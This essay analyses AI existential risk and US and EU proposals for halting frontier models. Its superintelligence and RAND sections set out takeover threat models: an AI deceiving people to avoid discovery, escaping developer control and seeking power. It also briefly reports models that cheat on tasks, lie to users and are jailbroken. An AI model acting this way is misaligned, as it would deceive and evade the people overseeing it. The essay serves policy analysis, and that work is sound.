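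Critics can also object that nobody could track so many small effects well enough to act on them. Kasirzadeh replies that this difficulty is a reason to build better monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. She would keep central oversight for the most advanced AI, where a decisive catastrophe could happen too fast for the network to respond.

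Under this division of labour, a developer would still have to resolve the dangers its own model creates. The monitoring network would handle harms that come from many products at once, where stopping any one model would achieve little. It could call for stronger power grids or more cautious automated trading, which would make a collapse less likely even if nobody could tell which company's AI had done the damage.

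## Does a single enabling capability count as an existential risk?

An enabling capability makes a catastrophe possible or easier to cause, but harms no one without further steps. For example, a model might be able to design a virus that could cause a pandemic, copy itself onto other computers, or build a more capable successor. Some people call any one of these abilities an existential risk in itself, while others think each threatens humanity only if the further steps also happen.

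Part of the dispute is over what "existential risk" means. Toby Ord counts climate change as an existential risk because it is hard to rule out that it could permanently ruin humanity's prospects, although he accepts that it may not be able to. By that standard, nearly every dangerous capability qualifies. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI researchers acknowledged a "non-zero chance" that AI would kill off humanity within a decade. This claim is similarly broad, since a non-zero chance could be five in a million or 50 per cent.

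A stricter claim is that once a model has an enabling capability, humanity faces a substantial chance of extinction or permanent ruin in the world as it is now, without any further breakthrough. People who reject this claim usually accept that the capability adds some danger, but they think the amount depends on conditions outside the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) calls AI an "enabling" technology whose risks come from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure. If that is right, testing a model on its own can't show how much it raises the risk of extinction.

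### Causes and risk factors

A cause is *necessary* if the outcome cannot happen without it, *sufficient* if the outcome always follows, and *contributing* if it makes the outcome more likely. A model's help in designing a virus is not necessary for an engineered pandemic, because human experts might manage without it. It is not sufficient either, because someone still has to make and release the virus. Self-replication would make a model hard to switch off, but the copies hurt nobody unless they also do something harmful. On its own, each ability is a contributing cause.

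Whether a cause is sufficient also depends on existing conditions. A lit match is enough to cause an explosion in a room full of gas, but not in an ordinary kitchen. Someone who calls virus design an existential risk may be assuming that willing attackers already exist and defences are poor. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) notes that society might control the danger from models that could coach amateurs in making weapons by restricting access to materials and to technologies such as DNA synthesis, so "no AI risk is only about AI". But he thinks it prudent to prepare for the world as it is, where those restrictions may be missing.

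Ord has a term for contributing causes. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he separates existential risks from existential *risk factors*, which raise the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one. An interviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books described them as things that won't end humanity but could make it much more susceptible to the threats that might. If *X* is an existential catastrophe, the contribution of a factor is

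P(*X* | the world as it is) − P(*X* | the factor removed)

Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and thinks that removing the possibility of such a war might eliminate as much as a tenth of that risk, or about 1.7 percentage points. He also thinks great-power war may contribute more than all natural risks combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes. These are personal judgements, but they show that a risk factor can matter more than many risks, so calling a capability a risk factor is no reason to ignore it.

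### An attack in four steps

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that some group tries to start a pandemic with an engineered virus. One attempt in ten succeeds in releasing a contagious virus. Vaccines, quarantine and other defences fail to contain one release in 20, causing a worldwide catastrophe. One such catastrophe in 100 leaves humanity permanently unable to recover.

| Step | Chance, given the steps before it | Yearly chance of getting this far |
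|---|---|---|
| A group makes an attempt | 10% | 10% |
| The attack succeeds | 10% | 1% |
| Defences fail | 5% | 5 in 10,000 |
| Humanity never recovers | 1% | 5 in a million |

In any given year, a successful attack is 2,000 times as likely as an existential catastrophe. Over a century at these rates, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one successful attack, about a 5 per cent chance of a worldwide catastrophe, and a 0.05 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe. Two people could accept every figure in the table and still give very different answers to "how big is the risk?" because each is thinking of a different step.

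Ord's formula gives AI's share of this risk. If attackers without a model would succeed only 2 per cent of the time, the yearly chance of an existential outcome would be one in a million. The model therefore accounts for four of the five in a million, which is most of the risk on this route, though the total is still small.

The weak point of this reasoning is its assumption that the model changes only one step. A model that helps attackers succeed may also lead more groups to try, because an attack no longer looks hopeless. It could help them choose a virus that existing vaccines don't stop, or attack hospital computers during the outbreak. Suppose it raises the four chances to 20, 40, 20 and 5 per cent. None of them rises more than fivefold, but the yearly chance of an existential outcome rises from 5 to 800 in a million. An analyst who updated only the chance that the attack succeeds,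 from 10 to 40 per cent, would estimate that yearly chance at 20 in a million.

Multiplying is still correct if each figure is the probability of that step given everything that has already happened, including the use of the model. Analysts can easily get this wrong when they don't know how capable the model is. Suppose they see a 10 per cent chance that a new model changes all four figures in this way and a 90 per cent chance that it changes none. The average risk is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 800, or about 85 in a million. If they average each step separately and then multiply the averages, they get only 13 in a million, because that calculation treats the four changes as independent when they would all happen together.

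Chin maps a similar route from a *hazard* through an event to its consequences. The hazard is a model or tool with dangerous biological abilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass death. Chin assigns no probabilities, but the map helps identify places to intervene. A developer can limit what the tool can do, and a government can prepare for the outbreak. A route with many steps gives defenders several chances to block it, unless the same model can be used to get past every safeguard.

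### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so the collapse of civilization did not qualify.

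The team examined how AI might exploit three dangers that already exist:

- *Nuclear war.* The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even by launching all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
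- *Pathogens.* A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to 100 per cent lethality, however. The attacker would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not say whether this scenario was likely, but did not rule it out.
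- *Climate.* Faster warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

The team came closest to disproving its hypothesis with the gases. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, RAND called this scenario "a true extinction threat" but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. A government or a company could in principle make the gases without AI. So although extinction is physically easiest to explain in this scenario, it is weak evidence about any model capability.

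Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to aim for extinction, gain control of the key physical systems, and persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid discovery. It would also have to keep operating without human maintainers, because it would still need to kill the last survivors after power stations and data centres had lost their staff.

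This supports the view that a single capability is only one of several things needed to cause an existential catastrophe. A model that could design a perfect virus but depended on people to make it and keep the electricity on would not meet the conditions. Willing humans could provide some of the help, and RAND thought it plausible that various human groups might one day attack with a novel pathogen. But those humans would also be vulnerable to the disease, and they would still have to hunt down the survivors.

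The team mostly studied the dangers separately, so its reasoning is open to the same objection as the four-step calculation. RAND acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine methods. A pathogen would not need to be more than 99 per cent lethal if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. Survivors of a collapse would also be less able to withstand the next natural disaster, so a catastrophe that left a viable population could still lead to extinction.

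The Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objects more broadly in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a future AI need not limit itself to three methods chosen by people less intelligent than it is. A reader replied that even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a strategy RAND had missed. RAND can't rule out methods nobody has thought of, but a regulator has nothing specific to test for or defend against until someone names a method.

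The Observatory's better argument is that an AI could take control without killing everyone. It notes that the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the population. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction slowly and by any means. The comparison with the Netherlands is loose, because a German army had already invaded the country, and the occupation ended after five years with help from abroad. After a worldwide takeover, no outside army could help. Permanent loss of control would also count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, and RAND's test excludes that outcome by design.

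### Why one ability might be enough

Even someone who accepts that a catastrophe requires several steps may have good reasons to treat one capability as decisive in practice. Testing a model for that capability is easier than estimating the other steps, and waiting for evidence about all of them could mean waiting for the attack itself. Testers may also discover the capability late, perhaps after the developer has released the model. If better defences would take two years to build and the capability spreads in two months, a government has to start building them before the danger is certain.

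A late response is less effective once a model's weights have been stolen, because the developer can't withdraw the copies. Karnofsky adds that a model with strong hacking skills could make it easier for a state to steal the next generation of models. One theft could then lead to others, each giving unauthorized people a more capable model. A model that could copy itself might cause the same loss of control even if nobody stole it.

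One ability can also lead to others. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the leading teams in frontier AI research had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each. If a model could replace them, running many copies of it could be like adding hundreds of thousands more. The models they helped build might soon be far better at making weapons, hacking and persuasion, even if the original was mediocre at all three. Training methods could change so quickly that researchers failed to notice models developing dangerous goals. A company or country a few months ahead might also gain a decisive lead and have incentives to neglect safety to keep it.

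For this reason, the case for treating automated AI research as an existential risk in itself is stronger than the case for virus design. Virus design affects one kind of attack, but automated research could alter every step of many kinds before anyone had tested the resulting models. It is still an enabling capability, however, and might not lead to catastrophe. A shortage of computer chips might limit the feedback loop, or the new models might be easy to control. Karnofsky himself calls the most extreme of these dangers speculative and highly debatable.

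### Superintelligence

If any single capability is enough, it is probably superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yet in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they say humanity can "probably survive" wars and economic upheaval caused by AI, as well as its misuse for cyberattacks or novel biological weapons. They think misaligned superintelligence is different because it could permanently take power away from humans, leaving them no way to correct the mistake.

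Superintelligence would, almost by definition, meet three of RAND's four requirements. A system far better than people at every intellectual task should be able to deceive them, gain access to machinery and work out how to maintain itself, although it would still need time and materials to build robots. The fourth requirement is the objective of causing extinction, which such a system would not necessarily have. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that this is little reassurance, since the objective could come from a flaw in training or from a malicious person in charge.

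Scher and colleagues dispute that the objective is needed. They think a superintelligence might kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else, much as humans have destroyed other species by taking over their habitats. RAND's conclusion that extinction was implausible unless somebody intended it was about nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases. RAND didn't examine a world in which machines had taken over most of the land and energy for their own purposes.

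The usual argument for this danger has two premises, which Chin summarises. The *orthogonality thesis* is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee kindness. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that very different goals give a system similar reasons to acquire power and avoid being switched off. Together they suggest that a superintelligence would tend to seek power whatever its developers asked it to do. Chin notes that people who make this argument typically don't describe the physical steps from power-seeking to extinction. They reason that a sufficiently capable system would find some way to cause it, just as an amateur can expect to lose to a chess champion without being able to predict the champion's moves.

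That reasoning is fair, but it depends almost entirely on the assumptions that developers will build such a system and that they will fail to give it safe goals. As evidence for the second, Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and that some models cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. These failures show that current training is unreliable, but not that a superintelligence would turn on humanity, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend their view of how hard alignment is. Superintelligence is therefore close to a sufficient cause only if it is also misaligned, and most of the disagreement is about how likely that is.

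### Physical limits and worn-out alarms

For abilities short of superintelligence, the physical world imposes limits that better advice can't remove. Chin describes the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. Investigators concluded that the attacker could grow, store and dry highly purified spores and had access to sophisticated laboratory equipment. The attacker had both expertise and intent, but the attack, which killed five people and infected 17 others, was very far from threatening humanity. However, anthrax doesn't spread from person to person as a pandemic virus would, so the case is better evidence that skill alone isn't enough to cause a catastrophe than that no attack could cause one.

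Defenders can also adapt. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is very good at fraud. Banks would notice the early cases and invest in better detection, perhaps using the same model, and might greatly reduce the danger before losses became enormous. Software developers can likewise use a model to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. Adaptation works best when the early harm is small and repairs are quick. It would help less in a pandemic, because a country can't develop a vaccine in the first week.

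Another objection is that using the label this way could lead people to ignore later warnings. If an authority declares ten capabilities to be existential risks, and each carries an independent five-in-a-million yearly chance of ending humanity's future, there is a 99.95 per cent chance that none will have done so after a decade. Many people would conclude that the authority had exaggerated, although all its estimates were correct, and they might pay less attention to an eleventh warning about a much greater danger.

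This is a reason to describe the danger accurately rather than say nothing. A warning of extinction can never be confirmed, because nobody would survive to see it come true. A warning that a model could help an amateur cause an outbreak is easier to test, because people can compare it with laboratory trials and near misses. It also lets the public support a filter or a security check without first accepting a long argument about whether humanity would recover.

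### Karnofsky's tripwires

Karnofsky's paper offers a way to choose triggers without settling whether a capability is existential. He wrote it in December 2024 as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. A *tripwire* in his sense is a capability that requires strong and possibly costly safeguards once a model has it, with delays to development or release if the safeguards aren't ready. A good tripwire meets five criteria:

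- It is connected to a plausible account of how the capability would cause harm beyond the risks society already faces.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could be difficult. If a cheap fix exists, developers should apply it straight away instead of waiting for a trigger.
- Without safeguards, the possible damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a "nontrivial" chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial" chance of more than $10 billion.
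- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The demanding tests are *limit evals*, the hardest tests that anyone could practically run within about a year. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through safe laboratory work as difficult as making a weapon. If the model passed, testers would still not know whether it could help with a real attack. But they would have no better test to run, so Karnofsky would have the developer assume the danger was real and act. Easier tests remain useful because a model that fails a prerequisite should also fail the full task.

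He proposed six tripwires and was candid about how much the case for each one varied.

| Capability | Possible damage |
|---|---|
| Advise a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Trillions of dollars, judging by COVID-19 |
| Help moderately resourced states to develop far more destructive weapons of this kind | Possibly well above a natural pandemic |
| Make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | Hard to quantify; could undermine elections |
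| Raise a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Hard to estimate; could include attacks on power and water |
| Find or exploit valuable software flaws dramatically faster | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Speculative, but some people fear extinction |

Automated research is the only capability included partly because of fears of extinction. Karnofsky thought the case that hacking could cause very high damage was probably weaker than the case for some of the other capabilities. One of his benchmarks was the 2017 NotPetya attack, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. OpenAI's 2026 finding about Astra concerned much the same ability as his tripwire for software flaws, so at least that capability did emerge soon.

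The criteria leave open the hardest judgements, such as what probability counts as "nontrivial", and Karnofsky presents the six capabilities as a sketch to provoke further work. Measuring harm in billions of dollars also suits pandemics better than stolen elections. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. This is another reason for people outside the industry to set the thresholds, though it doesn't refute his reasoning.

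### Acting without the label

Whether a capability is an existential risk and whether it should trigger action are separate questions. In the four-step example, the model raises the attackers' success rate from 2 to 10 per cent. This adds only 4 in a million to the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, so the strict claim fails, but it adds 4 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a worldwide catastrophe. The model would far exceed the limit of a government that allowed AI to add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the chance of an attack killing 1,000 people.

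Cost-benefit reasoning leads to the same answer. In principle, Karnofsky would require safeguards when they prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the benefits lost through delay. If a worldwide pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the model adds about $4 billion a year in expected damage. Safeguards that removed nearly all of that damage would be worth nearly that much each year, even if extinction were impossible. Vermeer rejects shutting down AI altogether because people care about its benefits, but this is not an objection to a trigger that delays one model until its safeguards are ready.

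A risk can also be existential even if restricting AI models might do little to prevent it. RAND found that a few hundred million tonnes of certain greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but inspecting chemical plants would be more likely to stop such a plot than restricting AI models, whether a human or an AI had planned it. Vermeer similarly recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. Each of these measures blocks a later step towards catastrophe and would also help against human attackers.

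Whether the danger is existential still affects how strong the response should be and when it has to begin. If tests find that a model can help with known weapons, its developer can add safeguards then, and loosen them if later evidence is reassuring. A superintelligence might be able to stop its developers from responding, so a trigger based on superintelligence would come too late. Scher and colleagues would therefore halt progress before AI can automate AI research, which they consider a step towards the existential danger.

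## Who may stop a model, and on what trigger?

Most triggers described so far lead a developer to report a danger or reconsider its plans. Far fewer let anyone else stop a model against the developer's wishes. The US government did so in June 2026, without a law written for that purpose.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare reports that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safety controls. The company considered these bypasses minor and common to other developers' models. According to Just Security, the government published neither the order nor its reasons, and most likely relied on export-control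 law. Officials lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

Ten days before the June order, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary reviews of new models. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* notes that the executive order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that officials can now suspend a company's main product under criteria the public has never seen. The June order had a decision-maker and a response, but nobody outside the government knew what level of danger had triggered it or what would end it. Several bills would replace such ad hoc decisions with a written trigger.

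### The same figure in a different job

California's disclosure law (SB 53) and a bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 both set their threshold at a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In a disclosure law, a developer's duty begins at that threshold. A developer that can't tell whether an accident would injure 40 people or 60 can cover it in its risk assessment anyway, which takes little extra work.

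In a law that lets the government halt a model, the casualty threshold limits when officials can act. If they can show a risk of only 40 serious injuries, they can't order a halt, however likely those injuries are. A suspended developer could lose hundreds of millions of dollars, so it has good reason to dispute whether the risk is 40 injuries or 60, and a judge would have to decide. The lack of a probability threshold also matters more. Under SB 53, the developer first judges whether a 1 per cent chance of disaster is serious enough to count. In a case about a halt, the developer and the government would argue for opposite answers.

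A threshold of 50 casualties can seem low as a definition of catastrophe but high as a condition for stopping a product, because regulators in other industries often stop products before anyone dies. In January 2024 the US aviation regulator grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft after a panel blew out of one in flight, although the accident killed nobody. But a limit of 50 need not mean waiting for 50 deaths. Each aircraft could carry well over 100 people, so the risk alone was large enough to meet that limit.

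### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, lists the conditions for blocking a model's release or use. The model must pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

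Fifty-one serious injuries or $1.1 billion in damage alone would meet the draft's threshold without any deaths, so it is wrong to call this a "50 deaths" trigger. Exactly 50 deaths would not be enough, because the draft requires more than 50. The casualties also don't have to have happened yet. Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed so far has caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage, but a model may still have posed that risk.

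Outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each large developer. Developers may pay them, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator who finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must report it to Commerce within 72 hours. To stop the model, the department must ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C. No other federal department, agency or officer may suspend the model.

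Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. One weakness critics can point to is that the draft requires a court order even while a danger is growing. Suppose an escaped model has a 3 per cent chance each day of causing a disaster. If the evaluator, the department and the judge together take two weeks to act, the chance of a disaster before the order is issued is about 35 per cent.

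The word "imminent" may do even more to narrow the power. A group might need several years to make a biological weapon with a model's help, so the harm would not be imminent. Yet if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, a court has only a few days to issue an order that could prevent the harm. A better test would be whether a halt now is the last good chance to prevent it.

The list of grounds for a halt also leaves gaps. The only weapons mentioned in press accounts of the draft are biological, whereas SB 53 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The draft is based on the Advanced AI Framework, in which Anthropic (2026) asks developers to test for four categories of risk, but press accounts list only three grounds for a halt. If those accounts are complete, an evaluator could find a grave danger that developers must test for, but no court could stop the model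 because of it.

Critics also object to who wrote the rules. In a September letter to the Senate, sent before the draft became public, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also asked it not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains.

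Anthropic replies that the bill would give the government an "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments" that it now lacks, and would also require testing, publication and outside evaluation. Most of those requirements would apply even to models far below the threshold for a halt. The June framework also says that any override of state law should be narrow and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits.

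The June shutdown is the strongest argument for requiring a court order. A judge would have made the Commerce Department give reasons, which would have made it harder for an official to punish a company under the guise of safety policy. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this protection because the Pentagon had banned the company in February, but the protection would help any developer that fell out of favour. However, the draft seems to require a judge's approval before every halt, when a judge could instead review an emergency halt a few days after it began.

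### Halting first and going to court later

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, takes the second approach. It uses the same figures for harm but lets the commerce secretary order a halt directly. An order can cover a model's training, a company's internal use of it, and its release, and can apply to only part of an activity, such as one group of users.

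An emergency would unfold as follows:

1. An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary has to show "adequate evidence" for the order.
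4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order based on a full written finding.
5. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at the time.

A developer could therefore be unable to operate for 45 days before a court heard an ordinary challenge, because judges can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final one is issued. Even then, a court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. This gives the secretary a great deal of power, though the time limits prevent a weak case from continuing through neglect.

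The bill specifies the conditions for lifting a halt in unusual detail. Each order must state what would end it and, where the developer could fix the problem, how to fix it. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those criteria, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days.

An order under the bill also covers modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer can't escape it by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. Violations can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to ten years. The halt power covers every developer above the bill's compute threshold, including small ones. Anthropic's June framework would exempt smaller firms. According to Baker Botts, it would apply only to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly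 research spending.

"Imminent" is a weaker requirement in the House bill than in Anthropic's draft, at least on paper. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a plain reading, the *risk* has to exist now or soon, but the harm could be years away, so the definition would cover the slow biological weapon. A developer's lawyers would reply that Congress must have meant "imminent" to add something, and a court might agree.

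The list of causes is also broader. It covers a model that helps to develop a "cyber weapon", which should include attacks that criminals direct at every step. SB 53 probably doesn't cover those attacks.

The two bills differ less on exclusivity than most comparisons suggest. The House bill also bars every other official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This ban might not have prevented the June order, because an official could have cited foreign access or national security instead.

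In routine reviews, evaluators would instead ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This resembles Jones's cost-benefit calculations for extinction risk, and his results suggest how far two honest evaluators could disagree. One who expects the model to cure diseases could accept a risk that another would reject.

### Other proposals in Congress

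In September, a group of senators negotiated over a *duty of care* rather than a fixed amount of harm. Under the proposal, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send in government auditors. The negotiators, who included Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were also discussing a role for federal courts in blocking models. A duty of care judges a developer's conduct, so officials wouldn't have to predict how many people a model might kill. But Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable", and until someone defines it, developers can't know in advance when they risk a halt.

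Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further on 23 September. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, as Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports. The pause would apply by default, without any finding that a particular model was dangerous. Such a pause would be very hard to evade by manipulating tests, but it would also stop harmless projects, and a slow or hostile government could prolong it by failing to write the rules.

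The permanent ban depends on a definition of superintelligence that testers would struggle to apply. The sponsors' announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or that could destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary had also included systems that *match* humans, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The change would matter because a model might match people in most fields well before it surpasses them. Testers could not safely find out whether a model could destroy or disempower humanity by letting it try. Developers could face up to 20 years in prison, so they would need a much more precise definition.

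A halt also has to be technically possible. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain ways of shutting down their advanced systems. The bill would not set a trigger for a shutdown, but the June shutdown showed why technical capability matters. A restriction on some of Anthropic's users ended up applying to all of them because the company couldn't separate them by nationality.

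### The European Commission's power

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

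The Act sets no casualty figure for this power and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. The Commission can therefore act on slow or unusual dangers, including the 40,000 small scams that fall outside California's definition, but developers have little warning of when it might do so. The power applies to models on the European market, so the Commission could take a model off sale there but would have difficulty stopping an American company from training the next one in the United States.

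### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that goes well beyond his company's October draft and no longer focuses on imminent disaster. According to the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use, under clear procedures, if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began to train it or use it internally, and before selling it.

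Under one proposal, regulators could stop a model's training or deployment if it passed a certain level of capability and its safety and security had not kept pace. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and would leave the levels to a qualified agency, but suggests no values. The advantage over the October draft is that officials would only have to show that a capable model lacked the required protection, rather than prove that dozens of people were about to die. The developer would also know how to end the halt, by adding that protection. But the proposal works only if the agency can say what protection is adequate, which Anthropic could not do for its own highest safety levels.

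Another proposal would require a developer with a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The agency could extend the wait, and safety work could continue during it. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Even if AI could design a successor overnight, a 60-day wait would allow about six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four, which would give people time to study each one.

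The agency can easily check whether a waiting period has ended, but developers could dispute whether a model is "significantly" more capable. As with a moving baseline for uplift, they could also improve their models in steps too small to trigger a wait, unless the agency compared each model with the last one that had gone through a waiting period. Safety research is harder to separate from capabilities research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it better at research.

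In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi welcomes mandatory risk reports and audits but doubts that they would have much force. A developer could satisfy the letter of the rule with a report that looked complete but revealed little. Zvi also finds that laboratories have not given outside evaluators the full, employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Any trigger that relies on evaluators is weaker if the developer controls what they see.

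The November outline also conflicts with the October draft on state law. Amodei now wants a federal law to set mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. The draft would reportedly override some of the state rules that might go further.

### Where each proposal stands

| Text | What allows a halt | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS Act | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | Private draft |
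| FRONTIER Act | Present or impending risk on the same scale, from a wider list | Commerce secretary, with court review later | Introduced in the House; Trahan is revising it |
| Senate proposal | Not settled; built around reasonable precautions | Not settled; courts may have a role | Under negotiation when last reported |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence; also any advanced AI until rules exist | Congress, then a new department | Announced 23 September; not passed |
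| EU AI Act | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | In force |
| Amodei's outline | Unacceptable risk, or capability without matching safeguards | Government agency | Published 30 November; not a bill |

The American proposals face a changed Congress because Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her new version of the bill would override only weaker state laws and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

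Even then, Democrats will lack the 60 Senate votes normally needed to end debate and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. A federal halting power therefore depends on Republican support.

### What stopped work in 2026

While Congress debated, companies stopped some of their own work. The table shows several of these pauses alongside the June order.

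| Period | What stopped | Stated cause | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | All access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a government order | Reported ways around the models' safety controls | Never published |
| August | OpenAI's internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability | Work meets the new rules |
| August | OpenAI's largest training run, for a few weeks | Astra's hacking ability, after the July break-in at Hugging Face | Tighter security and more safety tests |
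| Autumn | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model needed more time to meet safety standards | Model meets the standards |
| November to January | Anthropic's main training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Precaution: better security and alignment first | Anthropic judges the improvements sufficient |

Anthropic says it is delaying to protect its models' weights better and make their behaviour more reliable, not in response to any incident. It has moved dozens of technical staff to this work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Smaller research projects continue. Mynavi News reports that the company will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough in January.

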